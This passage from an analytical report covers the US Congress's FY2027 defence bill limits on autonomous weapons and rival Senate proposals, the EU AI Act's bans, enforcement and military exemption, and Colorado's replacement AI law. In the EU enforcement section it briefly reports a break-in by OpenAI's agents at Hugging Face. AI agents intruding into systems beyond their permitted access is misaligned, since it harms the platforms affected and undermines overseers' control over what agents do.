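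## Congress and military AI: turning Pentagon policy into statute

The main American rule on autonomous weapons is Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon wrote for itself and can rewrite. In June 2026, after the contract dispute with Anthropic, the Senate Armed Services Committee voted to put much of the directive into the defence bill (NDAA) for fiscal year 2027 and to add some limits of its own. On 8 December, the committee's leaders released a version of the bill negotiated with the House. Neither chamber had voted on that version at the time.

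### What Directive 3000.09 leaves open

The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) points out that the directive's standard of "appropriate levels of human judgment" still lacks a clear definition. Suppose a commander sends 50 armed drones to look for tanks in a valley. The commander might choose the valley, the hour and the type of target before launch, and leave the rest to the software. Or a person might look at a picture of each tank before a drone fires. Either approach could meet the standard if the reviewers accepted it.

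American officials have long argued that the right level of human judgment varies with the weapon and the setting. That is reasonable, since a ship's gun that shoots down missiles needs less supervision than a drone that targets people. But an inspector can hardly show that a unit exercised too little judgment if nobody has set a minimum.

The department can also waive the directive's reviews. Congress has mostly imposed reporting requirements. Its defence act for 2024 requires the department to report changes to the directive, and the act for 2025 requires annual reports on the autonomous weapons the department approves and deploys. LawAI lists a provision on waivers among the notable AI measures in the 2026 act. In June 2026 the government ordered an update of the directive, but it is unclear whether the department has issued one.

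The House leaned towards the same approach for 2027. A draft from the House Armed Services Committee included a section on updating the policy for autonomous and AI-enabled systems. Inside Unmanned Systems' *Senate Panel Would Authorize New Four-Star Command for Autonomous Systems* describes the House version as requiring such updates. If Congress orders an update without specifying its content, the Pentagon decides what the policy contains.

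### The Senate committee's text

The Senate Armed Services Committee approved its defense authorization bill by 18 votes to 9 on 10 June, in closed session, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FY2027 NDAA* (2026). All but one of the subcommittees had also met in private. Most of the decisions were therefore made out of public view, although deciding in public is supposed to be an advantage of legislatures.

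Bill Sponsor's *Senate Bill 4784* (2026) reproduces the text. Section 1647 begins by making it Pentagon policy to "maximize uses" of autonomy and AI. It then requires the defence secretary to ensure that commanders and operators can exercise "ultimate human responsibility" over the use of force, a phrase that came from Senator Mark Kelly, a Democrat from Arizona, according to Small Wars Journal's *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure 'ultimate human responsibility'* (2026). A weapon or supporting AI system should:

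- let operators supervise it during a mission;
- let a commander or operator stop an attack at any stage;
- allow manual control if an enemy jams or deceives it;
- give operators enough information to understand what it is doing and why;
- keep records of target data, the system's logic and the operators' actions, so that investigators can review an attack afterwards;
- comply with American and international law.

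Every item on the list applies only "to the maximum extent practicable", and the first three also apply only "when appropriate given system design". If a manufacturer built a drone with no radio link, the department could argue that supervision was not appropriate given the design. The first qualification applies even to compliance with the law, though other statutes and treaties bind the armed forces anyway.

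The committee also tried to define the directive's central phrase, "appropriate levels of human judgment," by dividing it into two levels. A weapon is at Level 1 if its failure would pose little or no risk to human life or safety, and at Level 2 if the risk would be moderate or high. Neither level specifies whether an operator must approve each target, or how long the operator must look at it first, so the phrase remains about as vague as before.

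Section 1647 would change who conducts the directive's review, although the Arms Control Association describes it as codifying the existing process. At the development stage, it would replace the directive's three senior officials with the under secretary for research and engineering, or anyone else the defence secretary chose. That reviewer would consult the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. Emil Michael was the under secretary when he negotiated with Anthropic over its contract limits. The section would make the review harder to abolish, but it would also make it easier for a defence secretary to get the outcome he wanted.

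Other parts are firmer. The Pentagon's testing office would have to ensure that systems work in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts. A repository would collect data on failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. Operators would take regular tests of their ability to identify targets by hand and would have a way to report concerns without fear of reprisal.

The text also bans using AI for any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon". This would turn an existing promise into law, since the Pentagon's 2022 nuclear review already committed the country to keeping a human involved. But an AI system that detects an incoming attack or proposes targets could still shape the president's decision, which may have to be made within minutes. The Arms Control Association notes that the committee did not ban AI from nuclear targeting.

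### Five rival bills

The committee drew on several bills, mainly from Democrats. Its text largely follows the *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act of 2026*, which Chris Coons, the senior Democrat on defence spending, and Jack Reed, the senior Democrat on the Armed Services Committee, introduced on 8 June. Kelly introduced *S. 4682* (2026) in the Senate, a proposal he worked on with Representative Suhas Subramanyam. Adam Schiff wrote the *Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act of 2026*, Kirsten Gillibrand wrote the *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026*, and Elissa Slotkin made a separate proposal.

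| Bill | Main subjects | Strength |
|---|---|---|
| Coons-Reed | Autonomous weapons, monitoring of people in the US, nuclear launch | Mild: relies on reviews inside the Pentagon and has broad exceptions |
| Kelly-Subramanyam | Human judgment in the use of force | Moderate: the committee adopted substantial parts |
| Slotkin | Military AI, including surveillance at home | More specific on surveillance than the committee's text |
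| Schiff | Autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons, surveillance, nuclear decisions | Strict rules, weakened by exceptions |
| Gillibrand | Autonomous weapons, surveillance, nuclear launch and targeting | Strictest: bans most autonomous weapons unless Congress approves them |

The bills differ most in what happens if Congress does nothing. Gillibrand's bill would forbid the Pentagon to develop or buy autonomous weapons, apart from a few kinds such as supervised defences against incoming attacks. The Pentagon could field any other autonomous weapon only if the secretary explained why a weapon under closer human control could not do the job and Congress passed a joint resolution naming the system and its mission. The approval would expire after three years.

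Coons and Reed reversed the default. Their proposal would let the secretary field a weapon that nobody continuously monitors if he judged it safer and more reliable than supervised alternatives, told the defence committees, and none objected within 30 days. That gives each committee a veto, which the courts might strike down. In *INS v. Chadha* (1983), the Supreme Court struck down a law that let one chamber of Congress overturn an executive decision, because Congress must normally act by passing legislation. Gillibrand's joint resolution avoids this problem because it is legislation.

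The Coons-Reed bill forbids the Pentagon to use AI to monitor, track or profile people in the United States without a warrant, "except for activities conducted in accordance with applicable provisions of law". This exception nearly cancels the ban. If an agency's lawyers consider the analysis of purchased location data lawful, the agency may proceed, just as it could under an "any lawful use" contract. Bloomberg Tax's *Anthropic Fears Lead to Proposed Ban on AI Killer Robots, Spying* (2026) reports that the committee's text also bans such monitoring, but the Arms Control Association considers its protections less specific than those in the other Democratic senators' bills.

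Gillibrand's wording is much tighter. The Pentagon could not use AI to match an American's identity across sets of data, map the person's habits and contacts, assign a risk score or build a dossier. In the earlier protest example, this would forbid the steps that turned 4,000 anonymous phones into a ranked list of people. The ban would cover the NSA and the Defense Intelligence Agency, which are part of the Pentagon, but not the FBI. It would make an exception for AI analysis to identify a specific and credible threat to military personnel or bases.

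Schiff's bill bars the Pentagon from using AI to track anyone in the United States with data from a data broker unless a court order or other law provides for it. But the bill's exceptions exempt unarmed platforms and "autonomous or semi-autonomous systems that are not weapon systems" from both the surveillance rules and the weapons rules. Read literally, they might exempt a surveillance drone or a program that searches phone records. Schiff is very unlikely to have intended this, and a court might read the exceptions more narrowly, but government lawyers would quickly notice the wording.

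### From the June text to the December bill

The full Senate never properly debated the committee's version. On 14 July a motion to end debate on taking it up won 50 votes to 46, short of the 60 it needed, according to LegiScan's *US SB4784* (2026). The House first voted down the rules for debating its own bill, then passed the bill on 22 July. The Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) says the December text is a product of the committee's version and the one the House passed.

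The committee's announcement does not list the AI provisions that survived. The June wording is therefore evidence of what a Republican-led committee would accept, but it may differ from what becomes law. The negotiated bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), also covers diplomacy, intelligence agencies, water projects and forests. Members have to accept or reject it as a whole, so an AI limit could become law without a separate vote, or negotiators could drop one without anyone voting against it.

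Parts of the bill encourage autonomy, including a section that sets "operational autonomy requirements" for uncrewed ships. Congress has generally wanted the Pentagon to adopt AI faster and to keep people in charge of it, but these aims can conflict.

Limits also had some Republican support. In July, Republican Tom Barrett joined two Democrats in proposing a House bill to require human control over intentionally lethal strikes (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Beyer, Barrett, Jacobs Introduce Bipartisan Legislation Requiring Human Control Over Autonomous Weapons*, 2026). In October, the left-leaning Center for American Progress was still urging negotiators to include strong limits in the final bill (*Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI*, 2026).

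### The strike on a school in Minab

Some legislators and campaigners cite an air strike at the start of the war with Iran as a reason to act. In February 2026 the United States hit a girls' school in Minab and killed at least 168 people, according to the Friends Committee on National Legislation's *Challenging the Pentagon's Push for Weaponized AI* (2026). More than 160 members of Congress have demanded an explanation.

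AI's role in the strike has not been established. The Friends Committee, a Quaker lobbying group that campaigns against autonomous weapons, cites early press reports that overreliance on AI may have been partly to blame. The official investigation was still open on 10 November. The military's reported use of Claude to identify targets in Iran does not show that a model recommended the school, that an officer relied on the recommendation, or that either made a mistake because of faulty data. There is no public evidence that an autonomous weapon carried out the strike.

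If AI did contribute, it may have recommended a target that a person then approved. Several of the proposed rules cover that situation poorly, and so does Directive 3000.09, which exempts weapons that only rank targets for an operator. Schiff's bill would exempt systems that only identify potential targets from most of its requirements, though it would still require testing. One part of the Coons-Reed bill covers military AI in general, but another excludes systems "that are not weapon systems."

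Gillibrand's proposal classes target recommendation as a "high-consequence" use. A senior official would have to approve the use in writing after testing and legal review, and the system would have to keep logs. The Pentagon would normally have to tell Congress 15 days before the first deployment. These rules might not prevent a strike like the one on Minab, but investigators would have a record of what the software recommended and who accepted it.

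*Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI* (Wilbanks and Ramming Chappell, 2026) also finds important gaps in the Senate's proposals for protecting civilians. The uncertainty about Minab is a good reason to keep records, whatever the investigation concludes, but a weaker reason to ban autonomous weapons, which may not have been involved.

### Who would catch a breach, and what would follow

A breach in a classified operation would come to light mainly through the Pentagon, which would hold the targeting records and run the tests. Operators could report a problem, but the committee's text protects reports about unreliable weapons and poor controls more clearly than reports about an unlawful purpose. Schiff's bill would give broader protection to people who report AI misuse and would require a report to Congress on serious incidents every six months. The Pentagon's inspector general could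 also investigate, but President Trump dismissed the incumbent in January 2025, along with more than a dozen other inspectors general.

The testing office, formally the Office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation, has some independence because Congress created it in 1983 to check the armed services' claims about their own weapons. Hegseth cut its staff by about half in 2025. The Pentagon's latest budget request would cut its funding by two-thirds, according to the Arms Control Association, while the Senate text would give it more work.

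Suppose the office can test 30 AI systems a year and the Pentagon has 90. It can then test each one every three years, which is how long an approval under the Coons-Reed bill stays valid. If a cut left the office with a third of that capacity, it could test only ten a year, and each system would go nine years between tests, while developers may update the models every few months. The office could instead test all 90 superficially, but then it would miss faults that appear only under realistic attack. Congress sets the budget and can refuse the cut. The negotiated bill has a section on the office's deputy directors and annual reports, but neither would make up for too few testers.

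Neither Schiff's bill nor Gillibrand's gives an injured person a new right to sue, and under existing law almost nobody could. Federal law bars compensation claims over combat in wartime and over injuries that happen abroad. In 2010 the D.C. Circuit also refused to hear a case from the owners of a Sudanese medicine factory, who said American missiles had destroyed it by mistake. The court reasoned that judges should not second-guess the president's choice of a military target. People who suspect surveillance would struggle to prove it, which is the problem that defeated the 2013 challenge to Section 702.

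Neither bill sets a fine or creates a criminal offence. Schiff's bill would require the secretary to stop using any system already in service that he could not certify after a review. But the secretary would make that judgment himself, and under the same clause he could submit a justification for "continued use" while the department fixes the problem. A commander who broke the rules could face a court martial, but only if the armed forces chose to bring a case.

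The Senate committee was willing to impose penalties elsewhere in its bill. A company that misused the government's data would face fines and lose its contract. The Air Force secretary's office could spend only 85 per cent of its travel budget until he delivered an overdue missile strategy. *Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA* (Field, 2026) notes that the Senate version contains many such travel restrictions. They work without a judge or a prosecutor, and officials cannot waive them on their own.

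Unlike a supplier's contract, a statute would at least bind the Pentagon no matter which company's model it used. It would not bind the CIA or the immigration authorities unless Congress named them too.

### Speed, secrecy and flexibility in war

Hegseth has said that speed is the priority in adopting AI, and in some fights a human decision takes too long. A ship under attack by dozens of missiles cannot wait for an officer to approve each shot. Coons and Reed, Schiff and Gillibrand all make exceptions for defences of this kind, so the objection that human approval is too slow has little force against their bills.

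Attack drones are a harder case. In Ukraine both sides jam the radio links between drones and their operators, and a drone that can find its own target keeps working after it loses contact. Schiff's bill would forbid a drone that has lost contact to attack anything a person had not already selected. If the operator selected a column of tanks before launch, the drone could pursue it through the jamming but could not attack a different column that appeared on the way. This is a real military disadvantage, because an enemy who knew the rule would have more reason to jam. But the rule would also prevent the drone from mistaking a school bus for a new target when nobody could stop it.

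Secrecy justifies keeping an operation's details from the public, but not from every outsider. Members of the defence committees already receive classified briefings, and requests for new weapons under Gillibrand's proposal would include a classified annex. Congress could go further and have the Pentagon send protected copies of its targeting logs to a cleared inspector. Investigators could then examine a suspicious strike without having to get the logs from the unit under suspicion. The copies would be a tempting target for spies, so they would need strict security and a limit on how long they were kept.

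The military's argument about unforeseeable combat carries more weight against a statute, because statutes are usually slow to change. But Congress has passed a defence act every year for more than six decades, so it has a regular chance to correct mistakes. An emergency waiver would cover the months between acts. Gillibrand's proposal would let the Pentagon, in extraordinary circumstances, deploy a high-consequence system first and notify Congress within 48 hours. Coons and Reed's proposal would let an under secretary waive an updated legal review because of a conflict or a "compelling national interest". The second ground is so broad that it could apply in peacetime, and the wording sets no clear end date for the waiver.

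### Writing a limit that can be enforced

Congress could make the human judgment standard much clearer without banning all autonomous weapons. For attacks on people, it could require a named officer to approve each target, or a specific group of targets, based on current information. Schiff's bill already contains a useful definition of such a group, which covers a particular formation of enemy tanks but not all tanks of a certain model. Investigators could check the officer's decision against the log, whereas a requirement for "appropriate levels" of human judgment is too vague to check.

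The rule should also cover software that recommends targets. An officer who approves 80 recommendations in an hour has an average of 45 seconds for each, and may be doing little more than pressing a button. Schiff's proposal would let testers examine whether operators have enough time to judge and reject a recommendation. Congress could make that test compulsory and require the Pentagon to record how often operators disagree with the software. A rate near zero would give inspectors a reason to check whether operators were still judging the recommendations, although the software might simply be very good.

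Withholding money is the most practical penalty. Congress could make funding for a weapon depend on an outside inspector's confirmation that its records are complete. Without that confirmation, spending on new copies would stop automatically, while units in combat could keep the ones they had. The inspector should not rely on the defence secretary for the job or the budget. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, could do this work if the law guaranteed it access to classified systems.

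Finally, Congress would have to decide what happens to a supplier that wants stricter limits than the law requires. Coons and Reed presented their bill as a response to the Pentagon's attempts to "blacklist and discriminate against" AI companies (Office of Sen. Chris Coons, *Ranking Members Coons, Reed introduce bill to require human safeguards*, 2026). Yet its restrictions concern how the Pentagon uses AI, and neither Schiff nor Gillibrand included a rule against punishing a supplier for its terms. Congress could add a short clause stating that openly stated limits on use are not, by themselves, a supply chain risk. The Pentagon would still be free to buy from another company.

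## The European Union's AI Act: binding limits that exempt the military

While Congress was still negotiating limits on military AI, the European Union already had a general AI law that exempted the armed forces. The AI Act, formally Regulation 2024/1689, entered into force on 1 August 2024 and applies directly in all 27 member states. It bans ten uses of AI and imposes duties on a longer list of high-risk uses. A company that breaks a ban can be fined up to 7 per cent of its worldwide turnover. Most of the high-risk duties have not taken effect, because legislators postponed them in the summer of 2026.

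### What the Act bans

Article 5, which the Future of Life Institute reproduces on its website, originally contained eight prohibitions. Nobody may sell or use AI in the EU that:

- manipulates or deceives people into decisions that cause significant harm;
- exploits a person's age, disability or poverty with the same result;
- scores people on their behaviour or personality, if the score leads to unjustified treatment or to bad treatment in an unrelated part of life;
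- predicts that someone will commit a crime solely from profiling or personality traits;
- builds face recognition databases by indiscriminately copying photographs from the internet or security cameras;
- infers emotions at work or in education, except for medical or safety reasons;
- uses faces or other biometric data to infer a person's race, politics, religion, union membership or sexual orientation;
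- identifies people live in public places for the police, with exceptions.

The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which postponed the high-risk duties, also added two bans that apply from 2 December 2026. They cover AI that makes realistic intimate images of an identifiable person without their consent, and AI that makes child sexual abuse material.

Several of the bans are narrower than they sound. The word "solely" in the crime prediction ban lets police use a tool that combines a personality profile with other evidence. A regulator enforcing the manipulation ban must show that significant harm occurred or was reasonably likely. The ban on copying faces is much firmer, and it describes Clearview AI's business almost exactly.

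The two new bans also cover how a model is designed. A developer breaks them if it builds a system for the forbidden purpose, or if its system readily produces such images and lacks reasonable safeguards. The omnibus mentions refusal training and content filters as possible safeguards. A developer that relies on refusals must therefore make them work reasonably well, whereas Google must adjust its filters if the Pentagon asks.

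### A job-ranking tool, from classification to a fine

High-risk uses are legal only if they meet certain conditions. The Act lists eight high-risk areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services such as credit and welfare benefits, policing, migration, and the courts and elections. The high-risk category also includes AI that keeps certain products safe, such as medical devices and lifts.

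Employment is on the list because software can repeat an employer's past discrimination on a large scale. Reuters reported in 2018 that Amazon had abandoned an experimental hiring tool that had learned to mark down CVs containing the word "women's".

From 2 December 2027, the AI Act will apply, for example, to a small company in Lyon that sells software for reading CVs and ranking applicants.

1. **Classification.** The European Commission's *Employment*, a page from the help desk that the EU's executive runs for the Act, gives an automated job matching and ranking tool as an example of a high-risk system. The company could escape the duties if its software did only a narrow procedural task, such as sorting files by language. But a ranking affects who gets an interview, and the European Commission refuses the exemption to a similar tool for that reason. Having a recruiter approve the ranking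 does not change the classification, according to the draft guidelines that McCann FitzGerald's *Employment Spotlight* describes. A company that claims the exemption must write down its reasons and register the system in an EU database, as the law blog Data Protection Report (2026) explains, so a false claim leaves a trace.
2. **Before sale.** The company must assess the risks, check its training data for bias, write technical documentation, build in automatic logs and make sure a person can override the software. It then declares that the tool complies. Among the eight listed areas, only some biometric systems need an outside body to check this.
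3. **In use.** The employer must assign a competent person to oversee the tool, keep the logs for at least six months, and tell applicants that it is using AI. The company must monitor the tool's performance and report serious incidents.
4. **Detection.** If the software marks down people with career breaks, most of them women, a rejected applicant can ask the employer to explain the AI's role and can complain to a national regulator. The regulator can demand the documentation and the logs. A public body that enforces equality law can get the documents through the regulator.
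5. **Penalty.** The regulator can order the company to fix the tool or take it off the market, and can impose a fine.

The company certifies its own tool, an arrangement similar to Boeing's unit and the chemical makers' code, but a public regulator can later read the file and punish the company if it is false. Applicants seldom know how the software scored anyone else, though, so the regulator would probably have to compare many applicants' results to find a pattern.

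INNOQ's *Article 99* sets out three levels of fine.

| Breach | Maximum fine |
|---|---|
| A banned use | €35 million or 7 per cent of worldwide turnover |
| Most other duties, including those for high-risk systems | €15 million or 3 per cent |
| False or misleading information to a regulator | €7.5 million or 1 per cent |

The higher of the two figures applies to large companies, and the lower to small and medium-sized ones. A group with a turnover of €2 billion that neglected its high-risk duties could therefore be fined €60 million. If the Lyon company has a turnover of €10 million, its maximum fine is €300,000. If it saves €100,000 by skipping the bias tests, the expected fine, p × F in the earlier formula, exceeds that saving only if the chance of detection and punishment is above one in three. An order to withdraw its only product would harm the company far more than the fine.

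The rule also addresses the problem in the two-firm example, because it binds every seller in the market. Faegre Drinker, a law firm, notes that an American or British company may fall under the Act if its tool assesses candidates based in the EU. A rival in Texas could not win the Lyon company's European customers by offering an untested version. Fines are harder to collect abroad, however. When the Dutch privacy regulator fined Clearview €30.5 million in 2024 under older law, the company replied that it had no business in the EU and that the decision was unenforceable.

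### Who enforces the Act

The European Commission's *Market Surveillance Authorities under the AI Act* explains that national regulators supervise most AI systems, while the AI Office, a unit of the Commission, supervises general-purpose models such as GPT and Claude. The omnibus extended the AI Office's supervision to most systems that a developer builds on its own model. If OpenAI sold a job-ranking tool based on GPT, the AI Office would supervise it, but a national regulator would supervise the Lyon company's tool even if it also ran on GPT.

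The AI Office can enter a company's premises in the EU, copy its records and question its staff about them. Before finding a breach, the Office must send the company its preliminary findings and give it access to the file. The Office must publish its decision, and the EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase any fine. Anthropic had none of these protections when the US Commerce Department acted against it in June.

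One weakness is that the Commission also promotes the AI industry. It has a special envoy for industrial AI and a programme to get European companies to use more AI. The conflict of interest is milder than at the old Atomic Energy Commission because the leading developers are mostly American, but it could grow if a European company became a serious competitor.

### Live face recognition by the police

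The Act lets police identify people in public places in real time for three purposes: to find missing people and victims of abduction, trafficking or sexual exploitation; to prevent an imminent threat to life or a terrorist attack; and to find a suspect in a listed serious crime with a maximum sentence of at least four years. Even then, real-time identification stays illegal unless the country passes a law allowing it. US Senator Gillibrand chose the same default for autonomous weapons.

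Police also need approval for each use from a judge or an independent authority whose decision is binding. In an emergency they can start without approval, but they must apply for it within 24 hours and delete everything if it is refused. They must limit the time, the area and the people sought, and report each use to two regulators.

The safeguards do not protect bystanders, because police searching for one suspect have to scan every face that passes the camera. The ban also does not cover recorded footage. Police can film a demonstration and run the faces through software the next day, which the Act treats as high-risk. The Act will require independent approval for most such searches for a suspect, but this requirement is among those postponed to December 2027. Until then, police have to follow only older data protection law and national rules. The ban does not cover shops and stadiums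 either, though general privacy law restricts their use of biometric data.

### Why the military is exempt

Article 2(3), as reproduced by the law firm Hannes Snellman, excludes AI sold or used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes". The exclusion applies to any kind of organisation doing this work, including private contractors as well as armies.

The legal reason for the exemption is Article 4(2) of the Treaty on European Union, which leaves national security to each member state. The Union cannot take over that responsibility by ordinary legislation. Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 24* reproduces the legislators' other argument, that public international law is a more appropriate framework for military AI. That argument is much weaker for an intelligence service watching its own country's residents, who are not on a battlefield. The European Convention on Human Rights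 still protects their privacy, but it has no specific rules on AI.

A product can also leave the Act's scope after it is sold. According to the last part of the same recital, reproduced by the German data protection firm DATUREX, a civilian or police system falls outside the Act when someone uses it for military or national security purposes. An intelligence service could therefore buy face recognition software made for the police and run it on live cameras without needing a judge's approval under the Act. The developer of a general-purpose model must still follow the rules for its civilian sales, but those rules do not apply to the model's use in a defence ministry.

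The exemption therefore leaves the two uses that Anthropic refused to allow the Pentagon outside the Act. The Act does not stop a European army from using AI to select targets, or an intelligence service from profiling protesters with purchased location records, as in the earlier example, if the service does so for national security.

Legislators may have exempted more than the treaties required. In *The AI Act National Security Exception*, Vogiatzoglou points out that the Court of Justice has applied EU law when a government makes private companies help protect national security, for example by storing their customers' data. Only surveillance that a government conducts without private firms is clearly outside EU law. Since governments buy most of their AI from private firms, a future ruling could narrow the exemption. Vogiatzoglou also warns that national security is hard to separate from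 public security, which includes ordinary police work against serious crime. A government that wanted to avoid the limits on face recognition would have a reason to describe a police operation as national security.

### Which duties apply now

The Commission proposed the omnibus in November 2025. The Parliament adopted it on 16 June 2026, and the Council, which represents the member governments, on 29 June. Garrigues' *The AI Digital Omnibus Regulation has been published* records its publication on 24 July, nine days before the main high-risk duties would have begun.

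| Rules | Original start | Start now |
|---|---|---|
| First eight bans | 2 February 2025 | Unchanged |
| General-purpose models | 2 August 2025, with Commission enforcement a year later | Unchanged |
| Telling people about chatbots and AI-generated content | 2 August 2026 | Mostly unchanged; older systems had until 2 December 2026 to mark what they generate |
| Bans on intimate images and child abuse material | None | 2 December 2026 |
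| High-risk uses in the eight listed areas | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in products such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

Systems already on the market when the high-risk duties begin are exempt until their design changes significantly. The Lyon company could sell one copy in November 2027 and keep selling the same version for years without the bias checks. Public authorities lose this exemption in August 2030. Software companies update their products often, so the exemption may not last long. But they will have a reason to argue that each update is minor.

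The AI Act already bans some hiring tools. The Commission's guidelines on the bans count recruitment as part of the workplace, so employers may not use software that scores applicants' emotions in video interviews.

### Enforcement so far

Member states had to appoint their regulators by 2 August 2025. By March 2026, only eight of the 27 had a national contact point on the Commission's list, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service (2026). In June, the Future of Life Institute found that nine states had designated both required types of authority, twelve had made partial progress and six had designated none. The law firm CMS reports a far larger number of regulators in *There are around 2,000 AI market surveillance authorities in the EU*. Its count seems to include the many bodies that already inspect particular products, and CMS warns that so many regulators may apply the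 law differently. A country can therefore have dozens of inspectorates with some role in AI but none ready to hear a rejected applicant's complaint.

The Commission has moved further with general-purpose models. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to evaluate them, restrict their sale and fine their developers up to 3 per cent of turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). The unit that evaluates models had 36 staff when these powers took effect (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*).

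On 1 September the Commission asked more than 30 AI companies for information about safety, security and copyright, according to *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies* (Mills, 2026). In November it sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about recent incidents, including a break-in by OpenAI's agents at the AI platform Hugging Face. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the Commission asked how many incidents had occurred, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed since. Neither the Commission nor any national regulator appears to have announced a fine under the Act by late November.

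Starting with questions fits Ayres and Braithwaite's pyramid, and the Commission needs to know what happened before it can fine a company. But it was still asking about the Hugging Face break-in four months later. In an open letter, three civil society groups, two members of the European Parliament and several researchers urged EU leaders to use the full range of penalties. They also objected that the most demanding rules rest on developers' own declarations, which the EU has too little capacity to verify. That criticism is fair, given that the EU has 36 people to evaluate models from more than 30 companies.

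### The cost of compliance

Businesses have objected since 2021 that the Act will cost too much and drive innovation elsewhere. The obligations for high-risk AI systems have not yet taken effect, so the best evidence of their cost comes from forecasts.

The Commission's 2021 impact assessment estimated the cost of compliance for an average high-risk system priced at about €170,000. Meeting the requirements would cost the developer €6,000 to €7,000, and checking compliance would cost another €3,000 to €7,500, for a total of about 5 to 9 per cent of the system's price. The organisation using the system would also spend €5,000 to €8,000 a year on human oversight.

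A company without a quality management system, the set of internal procedures the Act requires, faces a much larger bill. A study for the Commission led by the think tank CEPS estimated that creating one costs €193,000 to €330,000 and maintaining it costs about €71,000 a year. At the top of that range, the setup cost per customer would be €660 for a company with 500 customers and €33,000 for a company with ten. The objection is therefore much stronger for small firms than for Microsoft or Google.

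The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank that opposed the proposal, used the same study to predict that the Act would cost Europe €31 billion over five years and cut investment in AI by almost 20 per cent. The CEPS researchers replied that this estimate applied the highest costs far too widely. They expected only 5 to 15 per cent of AI systems to count as high-risk, and many companies already do some of the required work.

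The critics have better evidence from the EU's general privacy law. Rebecca Janssen and colleagues found in *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (2022) that about a third of the apps in Google's store disappeared after that law took effect, and that half as many new apps entered the store. But the privacy law applies to almost every app that handles personal data, while the AI Act's heavy duties cover selected uses. Users may also have been better off without some of the lost apps.

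Legislators accepted part of the objection. The omnibus states that delays in setting technical standards and appointing national regulators had made compliance more burdensome than expected, and that keeping the original date could significantly raise costs. Its explanation gives no cost figures. Much of the delay was also the governments' fault, since they had missed the deadline for appointing regulators and then cited their lateness as a reason to postpone the duties.

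The postponement gave companies that had waited another 16 months, when competitors had already spent money preparing for August 2026. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that the changes are mostly cosmetic and that the Act still demands too much of high-risk systems. If she is right, businesses gained time but still have the same problem, and applicants lost protection in the meantime. The omnibus does include some lasting relief, such as simpler documentation for small and medium-sized firms.

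In response to the wider objection, Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, argues that good regulation builds the trust that innovation depends on. That is plausible for hiring software, since an employer may prefer a tested product that is less likely to bring a discrimination claim. But her argument is political, and she did not support it with measurements. The forecasts of compliance costs are also incomplete, because none of them includes what wrongly rejected applicants lose.

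### Colorado's repeal

Colorado passed the first broad American state law on high-risk AI in May 2024. It required developers and users of AI in areas such as hiring, lending and housing to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination, and required users to assess the effects every year. The law was due to take effect on 1 February 2026, but the legislature postponed it to 30 June after criticism from industry.

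Colorado's AI Act never took effect. Elon Musk's company xAI sued, and according to LawFuel's *Colorado's AI Act Is Dead. Long Live Colorado's AI Act*, the US Department of Justice intervened and a federal court issued an injunction. Legislators introduced a replacement on 1 May 2026, and the governor signed it on 14 May.

The new law drops the duty to prevent discrimination and the yearly assessments, according to ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework*. Companies must instead tell people when automated technology will help make an important decision about them, explain a bad outcome, and offer a human review on request. Only the state's attorney general can enforce the law, with penalties of up to $20,000 per violation. The total could still be large. If a court counted each of 1,000 uninformed applicants as a violation, the maximum would be $20 million.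 The duties begin on 1 January 2027 unless xAI's challenge delays them, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026).

A rejected applicant in Colorado will therefore learn more about the decision, but challenging it will take more work. Under the old law, the employer had to look for discrimination even if nobody complained.

### Weakening a law in public

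Lawmakers in both Europe and Colorado gave in to business pressure over their statutes, much as companies had over their pledges. But lawmakers could not drop a rule as quietly as OpenAI deleted its ban on "military and warfare" uses. The Commission published its proposal eight months before the omnibus became law, so opponents could read every proposed deletion and lobby against it. Voters can also look up how their representatives voted on the final text.

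Publicity gives only partial protection. Negotiators for the Parliament and the Council settled the omnibus in closed meetings before the final votes, and Colorado's legislature replaced its law in less than two weeks. Large companies can also more easily afford to follow such negotiations than job applicants.

The law that delayed the high-risk duties also added the two bans and strengthened the AI Office's powers of inspection. The European Commission's original proposal, *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025), would have started the high-risk duties once the Commission decided that standards and other support were ready, with final dates as a backstop. The Parliament and the Council denied the Commission that discretion by writing fixed dates into the law, so a further postponement will need another vote.

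## Weapons treaties and the talks on autonomous weapons

The EU's legislators left military AI out of the AI Act partly because they thought international law suited it better. But no treaty deals specifically with autonomous weapons, and in November 2026 a United Nations conference in Geneva failed to start negotiations on one. Opponents of such a treaty, and of national limits like those before Congress, usually argue that a state that binds itself will lose to rivals that do not. Rival states are in much the same position as the two firms in the earlier example, but no regulator can fine them, so each needs to be able to check that the other is keeping the limit.

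Governments have agreed to give up some weapons. Their treaties on blinding lasers, chemical weapons and biological weapons provide very different ways of detecting breaches, and states have obeyed some of these treaties better than others.

### Blinding lasers

By the early 1990s, several countries were developing lasers that could destroy a soldier's eyesight from a long way off. The US Army planned to buy a rifle-mounted one, and a Chinese company was offering another for sale. In October 1995, the members of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty on weapons that cause excessive suffering or strike indiscriminately, adopted a protocol against lasers "specifically designed" to blind people permanently. States that join may not use these weapons or transfer them to anyone. They may still make and own them, and they may use other lasers to measure distances, guide bombs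 or disable sensors, even if these lasers accidentally blind someone.

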